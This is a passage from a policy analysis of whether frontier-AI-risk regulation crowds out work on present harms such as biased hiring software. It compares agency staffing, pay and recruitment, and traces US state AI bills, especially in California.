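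A complaint from the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) is closer to the displacement claim, because it concerns a conference, which has a limited number of sessions. In *Human rights and Equality Considerations in the International AI Summit 2026 Programme* (2026), IHREC told the Irish enterprise ministry that it had received no reply to an April letter asking for discussion of fundamental rights and equality at an October summit. IHREC did not claim that frontier risk had displaced these subjects, but comparing the draft and final programmes could show whether it had.

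Concern about frontier risk may help to get national authorities appointed. Before EU leaders met in Dublin in November to discuss AI, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to take formal action against countries that had broken their obligations. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος connects the missing authorities with leaders' alarm about rogue agents and cyberattacks. The legal connection is loose, since the AI Office, not the national authorities, supervises the models. But if the alarm embarrasses a government into appointing an authority, that authority will also take complaints about hiring software.

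Pakosta instead wants a central EU authority to supervise AI in place of national ones. Estonia would no longer have to search for specialists, but hiring software and frontier models would come under one budget, as they would with the single regulator proposed in the UK.

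## Whether the two agendas hire the same people

Agencies with separate budgets can still compete for recruits. If the ICO and UK AISI, for example, both offer a job to the same machine-learning engineer, only one can hire her. How often this could happen depends on how similar their vacancies are.

### Evaluation scientists and investigators

NIST listed the title and salary of each of the 34 posts it wants for CAISI in 2027. Ten would pay $169,279 a year and 21 would pay $143,913. The other three, for support staff, would pay $77,771.

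| Kind of worker | CAISI's posts | Bodies that need them for present-harm work |
|---|---|---|
| AI research, engineering and evaluation | 16 | AI Office, and the CFPB until 2025 |
| Computer and data science | 5 | ICO, AI Office |
| IT | 3 | EEOC, for its own systems |
| Cyber offense (breaking into systems to test them) | 2 | Few or none |
| Physical science | 2 | Few or none |
| Standards, management and support | 6 | Most agencies |
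| Law | 0 | EEOC, FTC, AI Office |
| Investigation and mediation | 0 | EEOC |

The EEOC most needs people CAISI did not ask for. The commission's staff union lists its hiring priorities in AFGE's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission*. It says the EEOC lost about 100 investigators in fiscal 2025 and has about 450 left, each of whom would receive about 196 new charges a year at that year's rate of filing. Investigators also regularly stop work on their cases to interview people who want to file a complaint, because the EEOC has fewer than a dozen senior support assistants trained to do this. The union wants 100, which would free investigators to examine hiring software, among other things. CAISI would be unlikely to want the same people.

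A union naturally asks for more of the jobs its members do, but a case about software also needs other specialists. If a screening tool passes fewer women than men, an investigator obtains the records, a statistician works out whether chance could explain the gap, and an attorney argues that the tool breaks the law. If the employer replies that the tool measures only relevant skills, the EEOC may need an engineer to test it with pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

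That engineer would do much the same work as an evaluation scientist at CAISI, who also designs inputs, runs a system many times and measures the results. Judging by their titles, up to 21 of CAISI's 34 posts (the first two rows of the table) might suit someone with her skills. But a discrimination case might need her for a few weeks and an investigator for months, so even if the EEOC pursued biased software eagerly, it would hire far fewer engineers than investigators.

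The frontier-risk agenda also has jobs that no civil-rights agency would advertise. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, advertised for a *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*. Model testers, in turn, have little reason to hire the antitrust economists whom the FTC's chairman told MLex he needed.

### One list of applicants in Brussels

The vacancies overlap most at the EU AI Office. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for the roughly 40 contract posts planned for 2027, mainly in the AI Safety and the Regulation and Compliance units. The Commission will place people according to their strengths and the office's "evolving needs".

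It wants technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The technology specialists could be experts on loss of control or cyberattacks, but also auditors who check AI systems against the law, or social scientists who measure AI's effects on society. They may build tests for advanced models and investigate breaches of the AI Act alongside national authorities. The lawyers need experience in digital, competition or product-safety law, which is useful in cases about both frontier developers and hiring tools.

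The office has recruited broadly since it opened. Its first call for technology specialists grouped ethics, privacy and bias with safety and model alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended (ERA Portal Austria, 2024). The Regulation and Compliance unit also hires its own technical staff and has advertised an IT post (European Commission, 2025).

If only ten of the new recruits can test a model and each unit needs all ten, every one assigned to one unit leaves the other short. This case fits the displacement claim much better than that of CAISI and the EEOC. A list of recruits by profile and unit would show, by the end of 2027, how the Commission divided them.

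### Why the AI Office struggles to hire

The Commission's hiring terms make the shortage worse for both units. Recruits start on a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. *Make a difference* (2026), the European Commission's notice for a lawyer in Regulation and Compliance, sets a nine-month probationary period at the start. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a test for contract staff.

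Some applicants may also have to wait more than a year. The deadline for the 40 posts was 8 September 2026, and the Commission expects to fill them during 2027. It can cancel the recruitment if the budget falls short. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer in 2025 that candidates had taken other jobs while waiting.

The office has also been slow to fill senior posts. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. Euronews reported in May 2025 that recruitment was still under way, and the post was still vacant that autumn.

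Nationality further reduces the number of candidates. Siddhi Pal of the think tank interface told Transformer that there were very few European AI specialists to recruit, and that many moved to the US or to cities such as London and Paris. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought there was also an unspoken political wish to balance nationalities. In its notice for the lawyer job, the Commission encouraged applications from citizens of 14 underrepresented countries, including Germany and Poland, but reserved no posts for them.

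In December 2024 the European AI Office offered lawyers and policy officers about €4,100 to €8,600 a month, or roughly €49,000 to €103,000 a year, with limited taxes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Job Opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy Backgrounds* (2024). Transformer put the range in later job notices at $55,000 to $120,000. At the exchange rate in Transformer's article, UK AISI's current range is about $88,000 to $196,000. The limited taxes on EU staff make the difference in take-home pay smaller.

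### Pay at UK AISI and the ICO

UK AISI also offers higher salaries than the ICO, though pensions narrow the gap. *Misuse Red Team*, a September 2026 notice from the AI Security Institute, divides a researcher's salary into base pay and a technical allowance. At the top level, the allowance is £70,395 of the £145,000 total. The institute contributes 28.97% of base pay alone to the pension, while the ICO contributes about the same percentage of the whole salary.

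The table combines the salaries in that notice with those in the ICO's *Head of AI (Regulatory Policy and Supervision)*, *Principal Data Scientist* (2025) and *Director of Technology Regulation*. The last column assumes that the ICO contributes 28.97% for all three of its posts.

| Post | Starting salary range | Salary plus employer pension |
|---|---|---|
| ICO principal data scientist | £57,815–£65,021 | £74,600–£83,900 |
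| UK AISI, level 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £76,500–£86,500 |
| ICO head of AI | £72,146–£81,952 | £93,000–£105,700 |
| UK AISI, level 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £98,700–£108,700 |
| ICO director of technology regulation | £91,276–£104,513 | £117,700–£134,800 |
| UK AISI, level 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £146,600–£156,600 |

Level 3 is the lowest in the notice. The head of the ICO's AI department, who must have recruited and managed an AI team before, therefore gets a slightly smaller package than an institute researcher one level above that. An engineer in her twenties may also care more about current pay than about a pension.

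The institute exempts these jobs from the civil service's usual pay framework for digital staff because they require expertise in frontier AI safety. A regulator could not easily give that reason when hiring someone to test recruitment software for bias. The pay rules therefore give the frontier-risk agenda an advantage in recruiting the few people who could do either job.

The ICO does want such people. Its head of AI has to deal with bias and discrimination, and needs experience of machine-learning methods that protect privacy. The data scientist job is a weaker example because it is largely about the ICO's own use of AI. If UK AISI hired the data scientist away, the ICO might not have to drop any investigations.

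The institute also recruits people whom the ICO couldn't. It may accept applicants of any nationality, while the ICO's post for a head of AI was open mainly to British, Irish, Commonwealth and European nationals. When an American researcher moves to London to join the institute, the regulator usually hasn't lost a candidate. But security rules restrict who can be hired for some roles. One institute post, copied in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, required a clearance that requires at least two years of UK residency.

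### Where staff came from and went

Most known moves between employers are within frontier-risk work. Transformer found from LinkedIn posts that at least two people left the EU AI Office for UK AISI in 2025. Friederike Grosse-Holz moved from UK AISI to the AI Office's Safety unit. It is unclear which unit the two who left had worked in. If it was Regulation and Compliance, they may have moved from work on present harms to work on frontier risk. They made up less than 2% of the AI Office's staff at the time.

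Other recruits came from AI companies. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for UK AISI, Jade Leung had worked at OpenAI before joining UK AISI, and Simon Möller moved from Google to the AI Office. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* reports that in its first three months UK AISI hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier labs.

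None of these people is known to have come from a civil-rights or consumer agency. But reporters tend to write about prominent researchers, so a junior data scientist's move from a regulator would probably go unreported. Work histories for the whole technical staff of CAISI and UK AISI would give a better answer.

### What happened to the FTC's and CFPB's technologists

US consumer agencies were already competing with each other for technical staff. When chief technologist Erie Meyer left the FTC after a few months, the agency had only nine technologists, according to Digiday's *As the FTC takes aim at tech giants*. She later became chief technologist at the CFPB, which began building its own team in 2022. Both agencies work on present harms, so staff moving between them would not have helped frontier-risk work.

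On 13 February 2025 the administration fired up to 20 CFPB technologists. Meyer, who had resigned six days earlier, told the news site Context that these were all or very nearly all of the agency's technologists. They had examined chatbots in banking and whether borrowers got clear information about how AI tools made loan decisions.

American Banker's *Trump officials fire dozens of Chopra's hires at CFPB* reports that everyone on a temporary "term" appointment got the same email, including financial analysts and research fellows. The email cited the White House's drive to shrink the federal workforce. CAISI's need for evaluators did not cause these dismissals. The technologists were easy to remove because they were on temporary contracts, which is a reason to worry about the AI Office's reliance on one-year contracts too.

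It is unclear where the technologists dismissed from the CFPB went. If CAISI hired any of them, the frontier-risk agenda benefited from their dismissal but did not cause it.

The FTC still has an Office of Technology. The FTC's *Bureau Directors* lists Ian Mason as acting chief technology officer but does not give the size of his staff. The agency's 2027 budget request lists the office among those that support both consumer protection and competition cases.

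The EEOC's technology office also lost close to 25% of its managers and staff and cut its contractors by up to half, according to the EEOC Office of Inspector General's *FY 2026 Management Challenges*. The inspector general attributes the staff losses to the resignation program, ordinary departures and the hiring freeze. These people ran the commission's own systems, so their absence slows all its work, but few of them would have tested employers' software.

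### AI companies pay far more than either side

AI companies are probably the larger competitor for the technical people both agendas want. Transformer reports that technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, and in some cases hundreds of millions. One million dollars would almost pay for six of CAISI's best-paid posts for a year. The 34 salaries NIST requested would total about $4.9 million a year, less than the combined pay of five people earning $1 million each.

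Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said the AI Office's salaries would look good in almost any other sector, but "they don't compete" with those for AI experts. If governments closed their frontier-testing teams, many of the researchers would probably return to the companies they came from and few would join an equality commission, so work on present harms would gain little.

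This explanation doesn't apply to most of the staff the EEOC has lost. AI companies are not known to recruit discrimination mediators, and the commission's investigators left while the government was offering paid leave to employees who agreed to resign.

### Sharing testers and tools

One technical team can serve both agendas, so a government would need fewer specialists. The people who test whether a model helps with cyberattacks can reuse much of their software to test whether the model ranks women's CVs lower than men's. They would still need a discrimination lawyer to help decide which differences matter.

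The closest documented case of overlap is UK AISI's criminal-misuse team with the Home Office, which works on present harms inside an institute that also tests frontier models. The team shares an employer and a research base with the frontier researchers, though it is unclear how many people divide their time between the two. The AI Office has planned for more sharing by recruiting for both enforcement units together. The European Commission also gives its European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which studies the algorithms of large online platforms, a seat on the board that coordinates national AI regulators. This gives them a way to exchange methods, but not a shared testing team.

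US consumer agencies shared technical knowledge before the 2025 staff cuts. The FTC's *Building Tech Capacity in Law Enforcement Agencies* (March 2024) lists the CFPB's technologists among the contributors to its advice on building technology teams. In February 2025 the administration fired most or all of that CFPB team.

Sharing specialists between the two agendas saves on salaries, but the specialists can still run out of time. If the FTC's Office of Technology is still as small as the team of nine that Meyer left, the investigation of the AI labs could take up most of its staff's time, even if the FTC has plenty of lawyers for its other cases.

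## State legislative calendars and the count of AI bills

State legislatures can run short of time too. A bill needs drafting, committee hearings and a place on each chamber's floor calendar. In many states it fails if it doesn't pass the first chamber by a set date, called the crossover deadline. If it meets that deadline, the sponsor may still have to negotiate a text that both chambers accept, and the governor can refuse to sign it.

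Frontier-model and automated-decision bills can compete at several of these stages. Most state bills on companies' use of AI go to committees that handle consumer protection, according to *U.S. state AI governance bills* (2024), an analysis by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). One committee chair may therefore choose between the two kinds of bill.

### A 45-day session and an eight-month session

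Utah's 2026 session ran from 20 January to 6 March. California's legislature returned on 5 January and could pass bills until 31 August, though bills had to pass their first chamber by 29 May. Two weeks of negotiation over one bill would take up nearly a third of Utah's session and about 6% of California's.

A short session can still produce many laws. *2026 State Session Recap Report* (van Erven, 2026) compares the states using data from FiscalNote, a company that sells legislative tracking. In its short session, Utah enacted 492 of 931 bills. New Jersey, whose legislature meets until late in the year, had enacted 280 of 9,742 by 17 August. New Jersey legislators evidently introduce far more bills than they expect to pass, so most would fail even if the session were longer.

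A bill that runs out of time one year can sometimes continue the next. Of the 44 states in the second year of a two-year session in 2026, 23 let unfinished bills carry over from 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracker from the lobbying firm MultiState. Sponsors in the other 21 had to start again. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas held no regular session in 2026, so sponsors there have to wait until 2027.

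A bill still pending when a session ends may have lacked votes as well as time. IAPP's *US state AI legislation* (2025) reports that in 2025, sessions ended before Colorado's legislature voted on late amendments to its AI law and before Connecticut's House voted on an automated-decision bill. Leaders sometimes let a session end without a vote on a bill they can't pass or don't want. Showing that the calendar stopped a bill would require evidence that the bill had a majority.

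### What research on attention predicts

In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue that one person can concentrate on only a few problems at once, but an organisation can divide problems among its parts and work on many in parallel. Legislatures do this through committees. The limit applies again when a problem reaches the leaders, who have to take major decisions more or less one at a time.

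If this research is right, a legislature that gains a committee and specialist staff for AI can work on more AI bills at once. A hearing on hiring software then needn't take the place of one on a frontier-model bill. Competition would move to the later stages, where both bills need floor time and the same leaders' support. A new committee may also attract more bills, since its members want something to work on.

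Arizona has become the first state with a dedicated House committee on AI, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that lobbies for startups. Elsewhere, AI bills still mostly go to committees that also handle other subjects.

### Many more bills, but fewer laws in 2026

MultiState counted fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. States enacted 99 of the 2024 bills and 145 of the 2025 bills, so the share that became law fell from about 16% to 12%. By March 2026, legislators in 45 states had introduced 1,561 AI bills, according to a copy of MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026).

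This roughly fits Jones and Baumgartner's work, which would predict that early stages expand faster than late ones. But the same pattern would also appear if many of the extra bills were weak or duplicated each other.

The totals say little about the two agendas, because MultiState includes subjects such as self-driving cars. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, which counts 144 laws for the year, sorts them by what they require:

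| What the 2025 laws do | Laws |
|---|---|
| Restrict deepfakes | 67 |
| Impose specific duties on companies that develop or use AI | 28 |
| Impose duties only on public bodies | 22 |
| Impose no duties | 27 |

In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026), who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, slightly fewer than the 121 by the same date in 2025. By Brennen's count, the number of states with a new AI law fell from 39 to 29.

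The lack of a Texas session could explain most of the fall in laws. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, reports in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* that Texas considered 41 bills in the five most common areas of AI policy in 2025 and enacted more than a quarter of them. That makes at least 11 laws, although AEI and Brennen may not count the same ones.

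AI bills are also a small share of the bills legislatures pass. Van Erven classified enacted bills in the 15 states that passed the most bills, using 2025 figures for states that didn't meet in 2026, and found that 2.1% were mainly about AI, privacy or online platforms. The sample omits California, and a bill on AI in hospitals counts as health care. Even so, leaders who wanted to pass both a frontier-model bill and an automated-decision bill could usually have found floor time by dropping a bill unrelated to AI. AI takes up a larger share of the agenda in technology and consumer-protection committees, so bills on different AI risks are more likely to compete there.

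### Counting the two kinds of bill

Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), of the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, used a narrower sample in *The State of State AI*. They tracked 210 bills from 42 states that could affect private companies' use or development of AI, leaving out bills on criminal law, elections and several other subjects.

About 30% of the bills concerned government use of AI or state strategy. Of the rest, 42% dealt with particular uses, such as hiring or health care, 29% with particular technologies, such as chatbots or frontier models, and 24% with liability and accountability. The remaining 5% were mostly bills that combined several subjects.

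Gluck and colleagues counted 20 of the 210 bills, or about 9%, as enacted. Those 20 included nine that had passed both chambers but still awaited a governor's decision. California's governor later vetoed at least one of the nine, a bill on children's use of chatbots.

IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) marks which technologies each bill covers. On 3 March 2026, it listed 13 active bills with provisions on frontier or general-purpose models and 19 with provisions on automated decisions. Two bills, in New York and Vermont, covered both, so there were 30 separate bills. Matching House and Senate versions count once when IAPP lists them together.

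| Kind of bill | Bills in 2025 | Bills in 2026 | Laws in 2024 | Laws in 2025 | Laws in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model | 6–7 | 13 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Broad automated-decision | 25–28 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chatbot | 8–9 | more than 100 | 0 | 2 | 14 |

The 2025 bill counts are ranges because Gluck and colleagues published percentages that appear to count some bills twice. MultiState's total for 2024 doesn't separate bills by kind, so the number of each kind introduced that year is unclear.

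California and New York passed the two frontier-model laws of 2025, and Illinois passed the one in 2026. Colorado's 2024 law is the only broad automated-decision law. The state replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, which the table doesn't count as new. Brennen's count of chatbot laws runs to July 2026 and covers laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, and similar products. A wider definition would add 2025 laws in Maine, New Hampshire and Utah.

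The change of source may account for much of what the bill columns seem to show, a doubling of frontier-model bills and a fall of a quarter or more in automated-decision bills. Gluck and colleagues put another 11 to 13 bills, on matters such as safety testing and whistleblowers, in a separate "AI safety" category. If most of those belong with the frontier-model bills, there were about 1.4 automated-decision bills for each frontier-model bill in 2025, almost the same ratio as in IAPP's 2026 list.

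### Did frontier-model bills displace automated-decision bills?

The record of enacted laws is more worrying for supporters of automated-decision bills. According to *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025), the number of frontier-model laws rose from none to two in 2025, while all of the dozens of broad bills against algorithmic discrimination failed. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of such protections in 2026.

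Most of the automated-decision bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked in 2025 failed too early for floor time to have been the obstacle. Nineteen never moved past introduction, and either a full committee calendar or a lack of support could have stopped them. A Virginia bill passed both chambers before the governor vetoed it, so a lack of legislative time didn't stop it.

IAPP's March 2026 list had six automated-decision bills in Hawaii, Oklahoma and Washington, and no frontier-model bills in those states. If frontier risk had been crowding out discrimination bills elsewhere, these three states should have had more success passing them than the rest. Neither Brennen nor Engine reports that any of the three passed a broad discrimination law.

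Federal politics may have moved the two kinds of bill in opposite directions. Brennen and colleagues think the Trump administration's hostility to diversity programmes partly explains the retreat from discrimination bills. They also think its push to block state AI laws prompted Democratic states to pass stronger ones, including New York's frontier-model law. If so, automated-decision bills would have failed even if nobody had introduced a frontier-model bill.

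A bill's chances also depended on how much it demanded of companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the most demanding frontier-model bills had failed while more moderate ones became law. Colorado similarly softened its automated-decision rules, replacing duties to assess and manage risk with notices and disclosures. But Illinois's frontier-model law weakens this explanation because it goes further than California's and New York's, requiring outside audits from 2028.

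### The rise of chatbot and child-safety bills

Chatbot bills are more likely to have displaced other bills. Early in the year, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) counted more than 60 of them in 30 states, and the total later passed 100. Their article, *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, says that chatbots and child safety "absorb the oxygen in state capitols". This suggests that other bills were crowded out, but the article doesn't name one that lost a hearing.

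Excluding the 14 chatbot laws, the number of AI laws passed fell from roughly 120 by July 2025 to 95 by July 2026. Part of that fall is because four legislatures did not meet in 2026, and Texas alone may account for half of it. Chatbot bills may have displaced other AI bills, which would explain some of the rest.

In 2025, California Senator Steve Padilla and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan each had one chatbot bill and one automated-decision bill, according to Gluck and colleagues. Both chatbot bills passed both chambers. Neither automated-decision bill did, and both were still pending the following March. If each sponsor could only push one difficult bill through negotiations, work on the chatbot bill may have kept the other from passing. But automated-decision rules affect many more employers, banks and landlords, so those bills may simply have been harder to pass.

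Chatbot bills also had advantages unrelated to legislative time. Parents had sued companies over chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm or held sexual conversations with children. Republicans supported the bills as much as Democrats did. Of the 14 states that passed chatbot laws in 2026, eight were fully controlled by Republicans and six by Democrats. By contrast, the broad automated-decision bills that passed a chamber in 2025 all had Democratic sponsors.

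Health bills shared some of these advantages, and they partly replaced the broad discrimination bills. States enacted at least six laws in 2026 that restrict health insurers' use of AI. Colorado's law bars insurers from denying coverage based solely on AI-generated data about groups, and requires a qualified person to make the final decision on any denial that AI recommends. The law is an automated-decision rule for a single industry. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2026) also lists duties to prevent discrimination among the new requirements.

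Wrongful denials of treatment and harm to children from chatbots are both present harms. If bills on these harms took hearing time from broad discrimination bills, one part of the present-harm agenda displaced another, and frontier-risk campaigners would not have caused that loss.

Chatbot bills did not clearly displace frontier-model bills, which Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found in six more states in 2026. Some sponsors combined the two subjects. Bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah would have required developers to publish plans for protecting children as well as for managing catastrophic risks. Concern for children might win votes for the catastrophic-risk provisions, but a combined bill could also fail if companies that would accept one set of duties fought it over the other.

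### Federal attempts to block state laws

Members of Congress have tried to block both kinds of state law. In May 2025 a House committee proposed a moratorium on states' enforcement of AI rules, expressly including rules on automated decisions. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then tried to add preemption, which lets federal law override state law, to the annual defense bill, but that also failed amid what Engine describes as bipartisan opposition.

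In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and told the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. The Justice Department later joined a suit against Colorado's original AI law, and a court paused enforcement before the law took effect.

The order said that federal preemption should spare some state laws, including those on child safety. This may have helped steer legislators towards chatbots. Brennen thinks chatbots and data centres would have attracted plenty of attention anyway. He found no simple pattern among the states that held back. By July, 61% of states under full Republican control and 69% of those under full Democratic control had passed an AI law.

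In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would block certain state laws on AI development for three years and create national rules modelled on the states' frontier-model laws, according to Goodwin's *Congress, State Lawmakers Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). By the time most state sessions had closed that summer, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, and Epstein Becker Green thought preemption unlikely in the near term. If the draft does not pass before the new Congress opens in January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

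The proposed 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing either kind of law, so both camps had reason to oppose it. Bipartisan opposition in Congress protected both agendas, though it was not a formal alliance between the two camps. The 2026 draft could divide them. People worried about catastrophic risk might accept losing state frontier-model laws in return for national ones. Campaigners against biased hiring software would gain little from that trade, but they would have less reason to oppose it if the final text left states free to regulate how employers use AI.

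## California and New York: frontier and automated-decision bills in the same sessions

California's legislature considered both frontier and automated-decision bills in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and New York's did so in 2025 and 2026. Following these bills through the same chambers in the same months tests for competition more directly than comparing national totals, because a single committee chair or governor could have helped one bill at the other's expense.

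In California, SB marks a bill that began in the Senate and AB one that began in the Assembly.

| Year | Bill | Subject | Author | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SB 1047 | Frontier models | Wiener | Vetoed 29 September |
| 2024 | AB 2930 | Automated decisions | Bauer-Kahan | Shelved 31 August |
| 2025 | SB 53 | Frontier models | Wiener | Signed 29 September |
| 2025 | SB 7 | Automated decisions at work | McNerney | Vetoed 13 October |
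| 2025 | AB 1018 | Automated decisions | Bauer-Kahan | Held over to 2026 |
| 2026 | SB 813 | Independent assessment of AI | McNerney | Signed 9 September |
| 2026 | AB 1405 | Register of AI auditors | Bauer-Kahan | Signed 9 September |
| 2026 | SB 947 | Automated firing and discipline | McNerney | Signed 30 September |
| 2026 | AB 1018 | Automated decisions | Bauer-Kahan | No Senate floor vote |

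Broad automated-decision bills did worst. The only present-harm bill in the table to become law covers firing and discipline alone.

### 2024: SB 1047 and AB 2930

SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. AB 2930, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covered software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. Companies would have had to assess it for discrimination every year and tell people when they used it. If an assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination, they would have had to fix the problem before using the software, according to Plural Policy's bill record, *AB 2930*.

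On 15 August each bill cleared an appropriations committee, which considers what a bill would cost the state. Senators limited AB 2930 to employment to reduce its cost, as Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Pared to Employment Acts* (2024) reported. SB 1047 would also have cost money, because its board needed funding. But the Assembly's committee handled SB 1047 and the Senate's handled AB 2930, so neither committee was choosing between them that day.

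The bills were also on the floors of different chambers for most of the session's last two weeks. The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August, by 41 votes to 9 according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. On the same day, the Senate voted 31 to 9 to suspend the rule that sets the session's deadlines, and then amended AB 2930 again. SB 1047 needed only a final Senate vote on the Assembly's changes, so it can't have taken much of the time available for AB 2930.

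The amendment left AB 2930 little time. California's constitution requires the final text of a bill to be public for 72 hours before lawmakers vote on it. The Senate therefore could not vote on the text amended on 28 August until 31 August, the last day of the session, and the Assembly would have had to approve the changes that same night. About 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned, Senator Thomas Umberg moved the bill to the inactive file, a list of bills no longer up for a vote (Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024)).

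Umberg chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, which had approved AB 2930 by 9 votes to 2, so he was not an obvious opponent. The Senate could have voted on an earlier version at any time from 19 August. Its members were still changing the text on 28 August, which suggests they hadn't agreed on what to pass. Bauer-Kahan's first version of the proposal, AB 331, had failed in 2023, before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

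Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the frontier-risk agenda's main bill that year, on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost. He said it would have applied strict standards to a large model's basic functions while missing smaller models that might be as dangerous. The bill had faced heavy industry pressure. Startups, large technology companies and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it, according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. Earlier that month, Newsom had told a technology conference that the bill could have a "chilling effect on the industry".

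### 2025: SB 53, SB 7 and AB 1018

Wiener returned with SB 53, which required less of developers. *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025) reported that large developers have to publish their safety protocols. They also have to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and the attorney general can seek penalties from companies that don't comply. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September (California Governor's Office, 2025).

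Bauer-Kahan's AB 1018 was a new attempt at the broad bill. It would have given people a right to appeal against important automated decisions and to have errors corrected within 30 days. Its progress was almost identical to AB 2930's, as the histories kept by Plural Policy and FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems* show:

| Stage | AB 2930, 2024 | AB 1018, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly privacy committee | 8–3, 16 April | 9–3, 22 April |
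| Assembly Judiciary | 9–2, 23 April | 8–3, 29 April |
| Assembly Appropriations | 11–4, 16 May | 10–3, 23 May |
| Assembly floor | 50–14, 21 May | 50–16, 2 June |
| Senate Judiciary | 9–2, 2 July | 11–2, 15 July |
| Senate Appropriations | 4–2, 15 August | 5–2, 29 August |
| Senate floor | No vote | No vote |

Both bills stopped at the Senate floor without losing a vote. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan announced on 12 September that she would hold AB 1018 over until 2026. Her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) says the pause would allow more work with interested groups and "productive conversations with the Governor's office".

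State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, moved AB 1018 to the inactive file the next day. He was almost certainly carrying out Bauer-Kahan's decision, although the move looks bad for frontier-risk campaigners. She had already announced the pause, and as a member of the Assembly she needed a senator to make the motion. Wiener had also voted for AB 1018 in committee that July, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025).

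Opposition and cost explain the pause better. CalMatters (2025), a news site that covers California politics, counted more than 70 opponents of the bill, including hospitals, business groups, technology companies and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, estimated that the bill would cost the state up to $300 million a year. Legislative staff also estimated that the public cost could be hundreds of millions of dollars. Those estimates are doubtful because the state's technology department had reported that no state agency used high-risk automated systems, but even an inflated estimate gives hesitant senators a reason to wait.

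Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, one of the bill's sponsors, said she had seen more lobbyists trying to kill AB 1018 that week than any other AI bill. She thought the bill could have passed and that its supporters paused it to work with Newsom. Gordon had an interest in saying the bill had the votes, but if she was right, the Senate had enough time to pass it, and its supporters probably paused it because they feared a veto.

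Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and an expert on algorithmic discrimination, came close to making the displacement claim. She told CalMatters she was disappointed that AB 1018 "isn't the priority for AI policy folks at this time", but didn't say what the priority was. She thought corporate pressure had contributed to the bill's delay, similar to the pressure she had seen while helping to shape a state report on generative AI.

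SB 7, by Senator Jerry McNerney, did reach Governor Newsom. It covered automated decisions at work, including hiring, pay, discipline and dismissal. McNerney had weakened it by removing workers' right to appeal and a ban on predicting their political beliefs or emotional state. Newsom still vetoed it on 13 October, calling it too broad. According to *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025), he complained of "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even harmless tools. He also wanted to see how well the state privacy agency's forthcoming rules worked before signing a new law.

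Both chambers of California's legislature passed SB 7, an automated-decision bill, and SB 53, a frontier-model bill, in the same year, so the legislature evidently had time for both.

### 2026: audits, firing decisions and the end of AB 1018

The 2026 bills are harder to classify as either frontier-risk or automated-decision bills. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive, a trade news site. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, presents SB 813 as a response to threats from the most powerful systems. But an auditor could also use the new framework to check a hiring tool for bias, much as Brauner and Chan hoped in 2023.

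The Senate passed SB 813 in January by 31 votes to 7 (FastDemocracy's *SB 813*). Bauer-Kahan's Assembly privacy committee took it up on 1 July (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026)). Newsom signed both audit bills on 9 September.

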